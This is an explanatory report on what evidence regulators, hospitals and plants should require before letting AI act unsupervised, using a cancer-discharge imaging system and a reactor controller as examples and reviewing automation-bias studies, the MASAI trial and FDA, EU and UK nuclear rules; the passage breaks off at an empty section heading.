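# What evidence should be required before AI acts unsupervised in safety-critical industrial and clinical systems

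## What it means to let an AI system act without supervision

An AI system acts unsupervised when its decisions take effect without a person reviewing each one first. People may still monitor it in other ways, such as auditing a sample of decisions every month or looking for trends in its logs. Hospitals and process plants have reasons to want such systems, because software can work through large volumes of data faster than staff can and can take people out of dangerous jobs. But a wrong decision in either place can injure or kill people. The US National Academies report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) includes both in its list of safety-critical systems, which it defines as systems whose failure can harm users, the public or the environment.

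The rest of this report uses two invented examples. One is a hospital imaging system that reads scans for signs of cancer, sends home the patients whose scans look clear, and passes the rest to a doctor. No doctor sees the cleared scans. The system's worst error is to send home someone who has cancer, because the patient feels reassured, nobody looks again, and the mistake may come to light only when symptoms appear months later. If the system passes on a healthy patient, the patient may worry and the doctor loses some time, but the doctor can usually correct the error. Missed cancers are a greater problem with software than with a human reader because the same mistake can repeat. A doctor who overlooks one faint tumour may well catch the next, whereas software that misses a certain pattern is liable to miss it in patient after patient, at every hospital that runs the same version.

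The other example is an AI controller on a chemical reactor. The reaction gives off heat, and the controller sets the flow of cooling water and the rate at which raw material enters. If it feeds too fast or cools too little, the temperature rises, which speeds up the reaction and releases still more heat. Past a certain point the cooling cannot keep up. Chemists call this a runaway, and the pressure can burst the vessel. Plants normally have protection layers, which are independent safeguards, such as an automatic trip or a relief valve, that prevent harm when control fails. The controller can also be too cautious and shut down a healthy batch, which wastes product and forces an unnecessary restart.

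Safety engineers call a source of possible harm a *hazard*. Loss of cooling is a hazard at the reactor, and discharging a patient who has cancer is a hazard in the hospital. The National Academies define safety risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, so both examples fit on one scale. Safety on this definition means that the risk is below the tolerable risk, the level that society accepts in that setting, which is never zero. The imaging system will harm people one at a time and fairly regularly, whereas the reactor may never harm anyone, or may do so once and badly. A hospital can therefore collect evidence by counting missed cancers, but a plant cannot wait for runaway reactions to count.

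### Four levels of autonomy

"Unsupervised" covers a wide range of machines, so a finer scale is useful. A convenient four-level scale comes from *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the UK's nuclear regulator. The table places both running examples at each level.

| Level | What the AI does | Imaging system | Reactor controller |
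|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Supplies facts or insight and suggests no action | Measures a shadow on the scan and displays its size | Displays a forecast of the temperature ten minutes ahead |
| Advice | Suggests an action, which a person must actively accept | Proposes "discharge"; a doctor looks at the scan and signs | Proposes a new cooling flow; an operator enters it |
| Limited control | Takes simple actions of limited scope; a person can intervene or veto | Discharges patients with clear scans and passes on all others | Moves the cooling valve by itself, within a fixed band |
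| Full autonomy | Plans complex sequences of actions across several connected systems, with little oversight | Orders further tests, books treatment and discharges | Runs the whole batch from start-up to shutdown |

Information and advice together make up decision support: a person still makes the decision. From limited control upwards the AI acts.

Both running examples belong at limited control, though the imaging system fits less neatly. Its output is narrow enough, since it can only send a patient home or pass the patient on. But Adelard expects some oversight at this level from an operator who can veto an action, and nobody in the hospital watches individual discharges. Staff could veto a discharge only if the hospital made that possible, perhaps by holding every discharge letter for a day.

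The levels grade how much the AI can do rather than how much harm it can cause, and even a single yes-or-no output can cause a death. A narrow output does keep the list of possible failures short. The imaging system can wrongly clear a patient or wrongly pass one on. The controller can set the valve too high or too low, or make it swing back and forth when the sensor signal is noisy. Adelard thinks that an analyst can have some confidence that such a list is complete, though predicting when the failures will happen remains hard, because a trained model's output can change sharply between two inputs that look almost alike.

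With full autonomy, probably nobody could list every sequence of actions the system might plan, let alone sort the safe ones from the rest. Adelard expects that, without significant progress in assurance, full autonomy will stay limited to uses that have no safety significance or that have outside constraints, such as a robot in an enclosed space. It recommends that work on assurance methods begin with the levels up to limited control, advice that applies fairly well to hospitals and chemical plants. Adelard also considers a person in the loop the most realistic arrangement for nuclear sites, but that judgment may not carry over to a hospital with too few radiologists.

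### Describing the decision and scoring it

Before anyone can test the imaging system, someone has to write down its *intended use*, which states what the system decides, for whom or what, and under which conditions. An example is "discharges adults referred for a routine scan whose images show no sign of cancer". PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a draft text on AI in medicines manufacturing from an international body of medicines inspectorates, calls for a detailed description that covers all common and rare variations in the input data, with an expert in the process taking responsibility for it. The draft also requires approval of the statement before acceptance testing starts. These requirements matter because a vague statement leaves the developer free to decide afterwards which failures fell outside it.

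The *operating conditions* are the range of inputs and surroundings in which the developer claims that the system works. Engineers often call this range the operational design domain. For the reactor it might read "feed between 15 and 30 °C, both cooling pumps running". Adelard includes how often inputs occur as well as their limits. Frequency matters a great deal because machine learning tends to do best on cases that are common in its training data. The National Academies describe a frequent problem with medical imaging systems, which are trained on data from a university hospital and then used in a hospital with a very different mix of patients, such as military veterans or people from rural areas. Cases that used to be rare become common there, and errors increase, even though every scan may lie within the stated limits.

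Two numbers describe how well the imaging system sorts patients. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that it catches, and *specificity* is the share of non-cases that it correctly clears. Take 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have cancer. If the system passes 18 of the 20 to a doctor, its sensitivity is 90%. If it discharges 784 of the 980 healthy patients, its specificity is 80%. It has then sent home 786 people, two of them with cancer. A single figure for accuracy would conceal this badly, since a system that discharged all 1,000 would be right 98% of the time and would catch nobody. (Machine-learning engineers usually say "recall" for sensitivity.)

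For the reactor controller, sensitivity and specificity suit only yes-or-no decisions. Sensitivity is the share of real runaway onsets to which the controller reacts, and specificity is the share of harmless temperature swings to which it does not. Plant engineers assess safety functions as a whole by their rates of dangerous failure, which they sort into bands called safety integrity levels.

The system also needs to be capable of *abstention*, which means making no decision and passing the case to a person or a fallback. For example, a blurred scan goes to a doctor, or a reactor returns to its conventional controller when two thermometers disagree. Many models produce a confidence score with their answer, which is an obvious trigger for abstention, and PIC/S proposes that developers consider an "undecided" flag for very low scores. But Adelard sees little evidence that such scores correspond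 to the probability of being right, and it advises against relying on them in operation. A developer who still wants to use the score could test it like any other output, and show that the system abstains on cases it should refuse. A similar problem arises when the system leaves its operating conditions. Ideally, as the National Academies explain, a detector identifies the departure and the system refuses to operate, but a detector that relies on machine learning will make errors too.

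### Verification and validation

*Verification* checks that a system meets its written specification, while *validation* checks that it is safe and fit for its intended use in real conditions. The National Academies describe verification as asking whether the system was built correctly, and validation as asking whether the right system was built.

Suppose the specification for a reactor controller requires it to hold the temperature within two degrees of the target. The controller does so for a month on a simulator, and the engineers consider it verified. The plant then installs it on a reactor whose cooling jacket has ten years of scale inside. The water carries off less heat than in the simulator, and the controller reacts too late, even though it still meets its specification. The fault is in the specification, which did not account for scale, so checking the controller against it could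 not have revealed the problem. A hospital's system could fail in the same way if it met its target on the agreed test images but its specification left out patients with metal implants.

Verification can provide much of the assurance for ordinary software, because engineers can write down what the program should do for each kind of input and trace each requirement into the code. Machine learning is used for tasks that nobody can specify this way, such as recognising a tumour from pixels, so the training examples take the place of a specification. Adelard points out that these examples may not match what the designers thought they were specifying. The National Academies add that such a specification will always be incomplete, since no one can collect data for every possible input, and that verification then has to rely on testing. More of the assurance must therefore come from validation,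 which is slower and more expensive.

The word "validation" has a second meaning that causes confusion. Machine-learning engineers fit a model on training data, use *validation data* during development to compare versions and adjust settings, and hold back test data until the end. Validation data in this sense is used to build the system, not to prove it fit for use. The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, warned of the confusion in draft guidance of January 2025. RAPS's *FDA issues draft guidance*, a news report from a society of regulatory professionals, explains that developers often use the word for data curation or model tuning, while the agency uses it to mean confirmation that a product can consistently meet the requirements for its intended use. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) compares the agency's usage with the validation of hardware, which may involve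 controlled mechanical, chemical or biocompatibility tests.

When a brochure describes an imaging system as "validated on 50,000 scans", those may be the scans its makers used to tune it. If so, the score overstates the system's performance, because the makers chose the version that did best on those scans. A buyer should ask whether anyone changed the system after seeing its results on that data. Even properly held-back test data has limits. If the developer split one pool of scans into training and test sets, both sets share the pool's flaws, and a good result, as Adelard notes, does not show that the model will behave as intended in use.

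### Who produces the evidence, and who judges it

The developer builds the system and holds most of the early evidence: the training data, the test results and the record of design choices. The operator, the hospital or company using the system, has to supply what the developer cannot know, such as the hospital's mix of patients or the condition of a plant's cooling jacket. An independent assessor who had no part in producing the evidence examines it. The regulator decides whether the system may go into use, or whether the operator's justification is good enough.

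Responsibility for supplying the evidence varies. For medical devices in the United States, the manufacturer includes the evidence in a marketing submission, which the FDA reviews. The agency's draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025), makes nonbinding recommendations about what to include. On a British nuclear site, the operator holds the licence and must demonstrate that risks are as low as is reasonably practicable. The justification for a computer-based system there has two parts: evidence that its developers worked to a high standard at every stage, and a thorough independent assessment of whether the system is fit for its purpose. Adelard finds that AI weakens both. Good practice in AI development is not settled enough to judge a developer against, and an outside assessor can often do little more with a trained model than give it inputs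 and examine its outputs. Independent assessment therefore provides less assurance than it would for conventional software.

Regulators are still working out what evidence to ask for. In May 2026, ONR published the findings of a seven-month project in which regulators and industry explored together how to assure new uses of AI (ONR, 2026). ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* acknowledges other regulators, nuclear operators such as Sellafield, the certification company TÜV SÜD and the University of York. Early cooperation probably saves everyone time, though a regulator that helped shape a kind of evidence may later find it harder to reject.

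Each party has something to lose. A developer risks recalls and lawsuits if it claims too much for its system, and lost sales if it claims too little. The operator is responsible for injuries to its patients or workers. An assessor risks its reputation, but it may be paid by the company whose system it is assessing, which gives it an incentive to approve the system.

A regulator can err by delaying a good system or by approving a bad one, and the two errors can do equal harm. Suppose that 2,000 patients a year in a region have a cancer that is visible on a scan, and that doctors miss 15% of them, or 300. If the imaging system would miss only 10%, or 200, each year of delay leaves 100 people with a missed cancer that the system would have caught. If the tests overstated the system's accuracy and it really misses 20%, or 400, approval adds 100 missed cancers a year. The harm from approval can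 be traced to identifiable patients and blamed on the system, while the harm from delay looks like the usual rate of missed diagnoses, so a regulator under public pressure has every reason to fear approving a bad system more.

The plant also loses a possible benefit if it waits, because a controller that corrects faults earlier could put less strain on the trips and relief valves. The National Academies describe the same tension in terms of tolerable risk, which damages safety if society sets it too high and innovation if society sets it too low. Adelard accepts that the benefits of an AI system can justify its risks, provided that the remaining risk is tolerable. These benefits do not justify weaker evidence. In the hospital example, the decision to approve or refuse depends on whether the system misses 10% of cancers or 20%, and the regulator can find that out only through testing.

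The first step is to establish what changes when advice becomes automatic action and which rules apply. The next steps are to set the pass mark, decide how much testing is needed, and prepare the test data with its reference answers. Trials in clinics and plants follow. The developer and operator then gather the results into a safety case, a structured argument for an assessor to examine, and the operator hands over authority in stages.

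## What changes when advice becomes automatic action

Suppose a hospital has used the imaging system as decision support for a year, with a doctor checking every scan, and an audit finds that the software and doctor together missed 2% of cancers. The hospital now wants the discharges to take effect without the doctor. It cannot judge from the audit whether that would be safe, because the audit did not measure how many cancers the software would miss on its own.

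Suppose the software misses 5% of cancers and the doctor catches 60% of those misses. Out of 1,000 patients with cancer, the software clears 50, the doctor stops 30 of the discharges, and 20 patients go home undiagnosed. Without the doctor, all 50 go home undiagnosed, two and a half times as many, even though the software is the same.

Nor can the hospital work backwards from the 2%, because many combinations produce it:

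| Software alone misses | Share of those misses the doctor catches | Increase in missed cancers without the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 20% | 1.25 times |
| 5% | 60% | 2.5 times |
| 10% | 80% | 5 times |
| 20% | 90% | 10 times |

The doctor's record when reading alone does not settle which row applies, because a faint tumour is hard for both doctor and software, and a doctor who has already seen the word "discharge" may look less carefully. If their mistakes were independent, a doctor who misses 15% of cancers alone would catch 85% of the software's misses, and the pair would miss only 0.75% of cancers.

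The hospital therefore needs to log what the software proposed before the doctor intervened, and score those proposals against what later turned out to be true. Keeping the log is easy, but follow-up is harder because missed cancers are discovered late.

### The reviewer's other work

Reviewers do more than catch wrong answers. They do much of this other work without thinking of it as a safety function, so it is easy to leave out of the plan for replacing them.

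A doctor notices when a scan falls outside the software's intended use, perhaps because it shows a child or the wrong part of the body, but the software may well return an answer anyway. If no doctor checks the scans, the developer has to test the system on out-of-scope scans and report how many it refuses. Runtime monitors, which watch the inputs and trigger a fallback, can catch some of these scans, but Adelard advises against relying heavily on them to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Such a monitor learns what is normal from the same data as the model, so both can miss the same unfamiliar inputs.

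Staff also notice faulty equipment. A radiologist recognises the stripe that a failing detector leaves across an image, and a reactor operator grows suspicious of a thermometer that has shown 71.3 °C for an hour while every other reading moved. When no one is checking, the evidence has to come from fault injection, in which engineers deliberately freeze, offset or cut off each sensor signal and measure how long the controller takes to hand over or reach a safe state. Slow faults deserve the most attention because a reading that rises by a tenth of a degree a week looks plausible throughout. Adelard points out that a wrong but plausible output may show no noticeable symptom.

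While a doctor reads every scan, an abstention adds no work, because the doctor was going to look anyway. Once the system acts alone, someone has to be available to read the scans it declines. If it declines 5% of 400 scans a day, the hospital must find a reader for 20 scans daily and show that none of them gets lost in a queue. At the reactor, the controller will tend to abstain when the process is behaving oddly, which is a bad time for a handover. Adelard expects most handovers to go to a person, since plants choose AI for tasks that conventional software does badly. Simple cooling control may be an exception. The plant has to demonstrate that the person or the fallback can take over from the states in which the controller actually abstains, which tests on a steady reactor can't show.

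The person who receives the advice may also have information that the software lacks. A doctor may have read in the referral letter that the patient has been losing weight, and a plant operator may know that a maintenance crew is working on the second cooling pump. After a year of decision support, a hospital can find out how much this matters by reviewing every case in which a doctor overruled the software and recording what the doctor knew. Where the doctor's reason came from information that the software never receives, the developer must either supply that information and test again, or exclude such patients from the intended use.

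Finally, the doctor who signs a discharge answers for it, and no test result can replace that accountability. The hospital needs to state in writing who answers for a wrong discharge, who may switch the system off and who tells the patient. Adelard separates role, moral, legal and causal responsibility, which is useful here because different parties can bear each one. For example, the developer's training data may have caused a missed cancer for which the hospital is legally liable.

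### How often reviewers follow wrong advice

All of this assumes that the reviewer was an effective safeguard. A sceptic could cite some good experiments to argue that reviewers mostly agree with the machine, or overrule it when it is right, so removing them would do little harm.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated output. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong suggestion, and, more dangerously for the discharging system, errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it.

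A trial in Pakistan tested whether doctors trained to evaluate AI output would still follow wrong advice from it. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the protocol. The researchers recruited 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including critical evaluation of its output, and gave each of them six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians, chosen at random, received sound advice, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of the participants consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage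 points after adjustment. Their first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. Since only half the flawed group's cases contained errors, the loss on those cases was presumably larger than the average.

The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. Members of the same team also ran a separate trial of 58 physicians. Their university, LUMS in Lahore, reported that doctors using GPT-4o scored 71%, compared with 43% for those using conventional resources. Advice can help on average and still lead people to make particular mistakes.

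Image reading is closer to the hospital example. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI prediction shown. The experts did better overall with the AI, but in about 7% of cases they abandoned a correct first estimate for a wrong one from the software. These reversals were no more frequent under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger.

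Researchers often measure how much advice influences a person by the *weight of advice*, which is the distance the person moves from their first estimate divided by the distance between that estimate and the advice. A pathologist who first says 40%, sees the software say 60% and settles on 50% gives the advice a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues fitted a related model and found that experts gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own. At a weight of 0.5, a reviewer whose first estimate was correct ends up with an error half as large as the AI's.

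For a discharge, the action taken after the reading matters most. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation with breast imaging trainees. Trainees who had categorized a case correctly still changed the patient's management to match an erroneous AI estimate 19.4% of the time. A hospital that tested only whether its doctors classify scans correctly would have missed these errors.

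The size of the effect varies widely. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, found that participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations even though they rated them as less trustworthy. It contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI of any quality. A hospital therefore cannot assume that its own staff will accept incorrect recommendations at the rate found in another study.

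There is less direct evidence on plant operators. In *Trustworthiness and Trust* (2025), Yamani, Jackson and colleagues reviewed 41 papers for the Idaho National Laboratory and concluded that nobody had yet studied trust in language models under the risks specific to running a nuclear plant. Airline pilots are perhaps the nearest well-studied profession. In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), pilots had to choose a diversion airport, and the AI favoured Hanover, which was running out of capacity. One of the eight pilots without AI chose Hanover without considering the traffic, compared with six, four and three of eight in the groups with different forms of AI support. The groups were so small that only the largest difference, six against one, is unlikely to be due to chance.

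### Whether a reviewer can make things worse

Reviewers also reject correct advice. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports that endoscopists looking for early oesophageal cancer disregarded correct AI suggestions and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) describes a similar pattern with alarms. People rely on them too little, and the person and the alarm together are less sensitive than the alarm alone. In five face-matching experiments, Carragher and Hancock found that people improved when they saw an accurate algorithm's decisions but never matched the algorithm working alone, because they overturned its correct answers and let its mistakes stand (*Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*).

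In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 assessments, and their first diagnosis differed from the software's in 499. They switched to the software's answer in 395 of these and were right in 379. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right in only 33. Rejecting the software's answer therefore avoided 33 errors, but the clinicians' final diagnosis was wrong in the other 71 cases, and the software may have been right in some of those.

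The opening arithmetic needs another term to allow for this. Let *m* be the share of cancers that the software misses, *c* the share of those misses that the reviewer catches, and *d* the share of the software's correct referrals that the reviewer wrongly dismisses. The pair then misses

*m* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *m*) × *d*.

With *m* at 5% and *c* at 60%, the first part is again 2%. The pair does worse than the software alone once *d* exceeds about 3.2%, and the experiments suggest that this is quite possible. This is the sceptic's best argument, and it is sound for a system that decides every case by itself.

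But it does not work for the imaging system. The doctor would still read the scans that the system passes on, and could dismiss correct referrals just as before. The second part of the sum stays the same, and the only change is that the doctor no longer catches cancers in scans the system has cleared. Missed cancers rise by *m* × *c*, or three percentage points, whatever the value of *d*. A doctor who rereads cleared scans can harm healthy people by calling them back, but cannot cause an extra missed cancer that way. Only an indirect benefit could offset the loss, such as doctors reading each scan more carefully because they have fewer to read, and the hospital would have to measure that.

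The reactor is different because an operator can override the controller in either direction. If a plant finds that its operators' interventions do more harm than good, it has a case for removing the operators from routine control, though it still has to replace their other work.

### The MASAI trial

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested AI as support for radiologists, so it is not evidence for software reading mammograms alone. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to that standard or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10 and helped radiologists find suspicious areas. Examinations scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those scoring 10 went to two (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts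 interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*).

The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a trial in which radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and had a 44.2% lower reading workload. Extra detections alone would not prove a benefit, because screening can also find cancers that would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after screening has failed to detect them, either between rounds or within two years of the last scheduled round.

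*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports a final result of 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The researchers set out to show that AI support was at most 20% worse (non-inferiority). The confidence interval, 0.65 to 1.18, was just inside that limit. AusDoc's headline of a 12% cut overstates the result, because the data are also compatible with an 18% increase. Sensitivity rose more convincingly, from 73.8% to 80.5%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

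This is strong evidence for AI-supported reading. Yet at least one radiologist read every mammogram in the trial, and the software never sent a woman home. It decided who got a second reader. Estimating what would happen without the first reader as well would require the number of cancers that single radiologists found among the examinations with scores of 1 to 9, since a system that discharged all those women would have missed them. If those cancers made up a tenth of all detected cancers, or 0.64 per 1,000, and all of them surfaced before the next screening round, misses would rise from 1.55 to 2.19 per 1,000. That rate would be 24% above standard reading and outside the trial's own limit. The managed-care journal AJMC reported that Gommers herself said the results potentially justify using AI to ease the pressure on radiologists' workloads.

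Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer to the question. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes its design, in which the software read examinations alongside two radiologists who did not see its results. Because all three judged separately, the researchers could calculate what each would have found alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the software's detection rate was 0.98 times that of the two radiologists, with a confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.04. That is encouraging, and a good reason to run a trial in which software decides alone. But in this study two radiologists also read every examination, and any that the software flagged went to a conference for a decision.

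### Supervision in name only

A hospital or plant may prefer to keep a person nominally in charge, but whether that protects anyone depends on what the person can do in the time available.

Suppose the reactor can run away four minutes after it loses cooling. An operator who needs one minute to notice, two to work out the cause and two to act is no safeguard, however competent. Adelard breaks the handling of an error into steps that include detecting, explaining and controlling it, and a plant can assign a time to each. In the hospital, the problem is volume. A doctor with a day to veto 300 discharge letters needs five hours even at one minute each, and few hospitals would buy the software if it took up that much of a doctor's time. Adelard observes that organisations may introduce AI to raise throughput or to employ less skilled staff, and either makes the remaining reviewer a weaker safeguard.

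People also lose skill when automation does the task for them. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) describes how operators of highly automated plants spend long periods only monitoring, then suddenly become essential when the automation fails. They have to take over when the process is hardest to control and they have had the least recent practice. Adelard thinks that people who answer for an AI system's output need to be able to do the task themselves, by hand or with conventional tools. A radiologist who sees only the scans that the software passes on will probably become somewhat worse at recognising a normal scan, and so at judging which scans the software should have cleared.

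*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that a person may remain formally responsible for a decision while the system shapes their attention and confidence enough to steer their judgement. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) finds the danger greatest where institutions rely on a human decision but a machine directs it. In a simulated chemical-plant task, participants rated a human adviser at 4.42 for responsibility and an AI adviser at 2.81, according to *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues*. If people are reluctant to hold the software responsible, they are likely to blame the operator instead, even one who could not have prevented the accident. The plant then has less reason to fix the controller.

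### When supervision works, and how to test it

Supervision can work, but the hospital or plant should test whether it does. The most direct test is to seed errors. The hospital mixes scans that the software is known to have wrongly cleared into a doctor's ordinary list, without marking them, and counts how many the doctor catches. It can use old scans with known outcomes, so that no patient depends on the result. The share caught is an estimate of *c*. If the doctor catches 30 of 50, the estimate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 72%. If the software misses 5% of cancers, the software and doctor together then miss between 1.4% and 2.7%, counting only the uncertainty in *c*. If the doctor catches only five of the 50, the estimate is 10%, and the doctor's review adds little protection.

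The doctor is more likely to pass if the software's answer stays hidden until the doctor has recorded a view, as in ScreenTrustCAD. This takes extra time, so a hospital can do it for a random sample of cases. It can then track automation bias from month to month by counting how often doctors change a correct answer after seeing the software's.

Disagreeing also has to be easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI and were less likely to correct a wrong one when the correction took extra effort. If accepting a discharge takes one click and refusing it takes a form with six fields, the form adds to the hazard. The hospital can run the seeded errors through this layout and through one where refusing is as easy as accepting, then compare how many errors staff catch in each.

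Operators need a way to check a recommendation before they act on it. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* describes a test for power-grid engineers with two consoles, one representing the live grid and the other a study console where they could explore a solution first. Each participant had to identify the problem, choose a remedy and carry it out, so the test covered the whole task rather than just whether people trusted the tool.

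To measure time to intervene, a plant can adapt the experiment by Amazu and colleagues, in which 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, operated a simulated formaldehyde plant. They were split into four groups with different levels of support, and one group had AI advice. In the hardest scenario, the reactor's cooling failed during a flood of alarms, and the operator had to prevent a shutdown or overheating for 18 minutes until a colleague in the field could repair the cooling. The simulator logged the time from the fault to the switch to manual control and whether the reactor survived. A plant's control system already records much of the same data, so these measurements need no special equipment such as eye trackers.

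The plant should run the drill with its own operators and start the fault after several uneventful hours, because a volunteer who knows that something will go wrong in the next 20 minutes is far more alert than an operator at four in the morning. It should repeat the drill after about six months, because operators come to trust a system that has performed well for a long time. It should also repeat the drill after every update, because retraining can introduce errors where operators have learned not to look.

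### What carries over from decision support

The checklist below assumes that the software version and its settings stay the same. If the developer makes the system more cautious before letting it act unsupervised, which is often sensible, the evidence for every row that depends on its accuracy has to be collected again.

| Evidence from use with a reviewer | Does it carry over? | What to produce anew |
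|---|---|---|
| Verification of the software against its specification | Yes | Tests of the new link from output to action, such as the discharge letter or the valve command |
| Accuracy of the software alone on independent test data | Yes, if the patients or process conditions match | Accuracy on local cases, including rare ones |
| Miss rate of software and reviewer together | No | The software's own miss rate, from outputs logged before review and follow-up of cleared patients |
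| Trials of supported use, such as MASAI | Only as grounds for a further trial | A trial in which the software's decisions take effect |
| Records of overrides and the reasons for them | Yes, as a list of hazards | Proof that a new input, an exclusion or another safeguard covers each reason |
| Equipment faults and out-of-scope inputs that staff noticed | Yes, as a list of test cases | Fault-injection results and refusal rates |
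| Abstention rate | Yes | Proof that staff or a fallback can take every abstention in time |
| Studies of how well users understand the output | Mostly no | Seeded-error tests and timed drills for anyone who still supervises |
| The reviewer's signature | No | A written allocation of responsibility, with the authority to stop the system |

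## Which rules decide what evidence must be shown

The laws and standards that cover a system determine how much of this evidence a developer or operator must produce and who examines it. The table compares seven regimes as they stood in late 2026. None of them bans unsupervised decisions outright or sets a numerical limit on missed cancers or runaway reactions.

| Regime | Legal status in late 2026 | Is unsupervised use allowed? | Evidence demanded |
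|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | Device law in force; guidance on AI devices still a draft | Yes, if the FDA authorises that intended use | Equivalence to an existing device, or direct evidence of safety and effectiveness; any special controls |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | In force | Yes; no rule requires review of each output | Clinical evaluation and technical file, usually examined by a notified body |
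| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | In force, but high-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Yes, if people can oversee, override and stop the system | Risk management, data quality, logs, human oversight, declared accuracy |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from January 2027 | Yes, within limits set by the risk assessment | Third-party assessment of self-evolving safety components |
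| EU GMP Annex 22 (medicines manufacturing) | Draft | Yes for static, deterministic models; no for generative or self-learning models in critical uses | Tests against criteria fixed in advance, reasons behind decisions, monitoring |
| IEC 61508 and related standards | Voluntary, though regulators and customers often expect them; AI supplements are informative or in draft | No general ban, but no settled route for most machine learning in a safety function | Hazard analysis, a target integrity level, control of random and systematic failures |
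| UK nuclear regulation | In force | Yes, if the operator can justify it | A safety case, with no prescribed test |

### Medical devices in the United States

US law exempts decision support software from device regulation if it meets four conditions, which are listed in Mondaq's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with ordinary medical information, must give a clinician options instead of orders, and must explain its recommendations well enough for the clinician to review their basis. The imaging system reads scans, so it fails the first condition and would be a regulated device even if a doctor checked every result.

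In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its reading of these conditions. According to Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?*, software for time-critical decisions no longer loses the exemption automatically, but the agency still counts urgency against it because hurried clinicians are more prone to automation bias. The exemption depends on a reviewer with the time and information to disagree, which an unsupervised system lacks.

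For software that counts as a device, the intended use largely determines the risk class and the route to market. Class I devices carry the least risk, and most need no FDA review before sale. Most class II devices go through the *510(k)* route, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Class III devices need *premarket approval*, for which the manufacturer must show that the device itself is safe and effective, normally with clinical trials. A device with no comparable product on the market falls into class III by default, but the manufacturer can use the *De Novo* route to ask the FDA to place it in class I or II if the risk is low enough.

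*Special controls* are requirements that the FDA sets for one type of class II device, such as performance tests, labelling or follow-up after sale. When the agency puts a new type of device into class II through De Novo, it writes special controls for that type, and later products of the same type have to meet them. In 2018 the FDA used this route for software that detects diabetic eye disease and reports a result without a doctor interpreting the images, so US device law can allow an unsupervised decision.

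Suppose the developer of the imaging system already has 510(k) clearance for it as an aid to radiologists. The developer cannot remove the radiologist from the instructions without further FDA review. Substantial equivalence requires the same intended use as the earlier product, and sending patients home without a doctor's review is very probably a new use. The developer would need De Novo classification or premarket approval, and the FDA would probably expect clinical data on the software's own decisions.

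The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 describes what to include in an application for an AI device. Its 67 pages cover the product's whole life, including how and when applicants should describe their plans for monitoring performance after sale (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). According to DLA Piper, the main themes are transparency, bias, data quality, human factors, change management and cybersecurity. The guidance also has appendices on performance validation and usability, and a sample *model card*, a short public summary of what a model does and how it performed. Separate final guidance covers plans for changing a device after approval. The FDA encourages developers to consult it early if they use new validation methods, and the developer of a discharging system would be wise to do so.

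The draft is not final. The FDA marks it "not for implementation" and, in *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, put it on the B-list of documents to finish if resources permitted. Finalising it has since become one of the agency's top priorities for the 12 months from October 2026, according to Taylor (2026) in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. Even the final version will only make recommendations, so a developer can depart from it with good reason. The binding requirements are in the statute, the regulations and any special controls.

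### The FDA's ideas on autonomous generative AI

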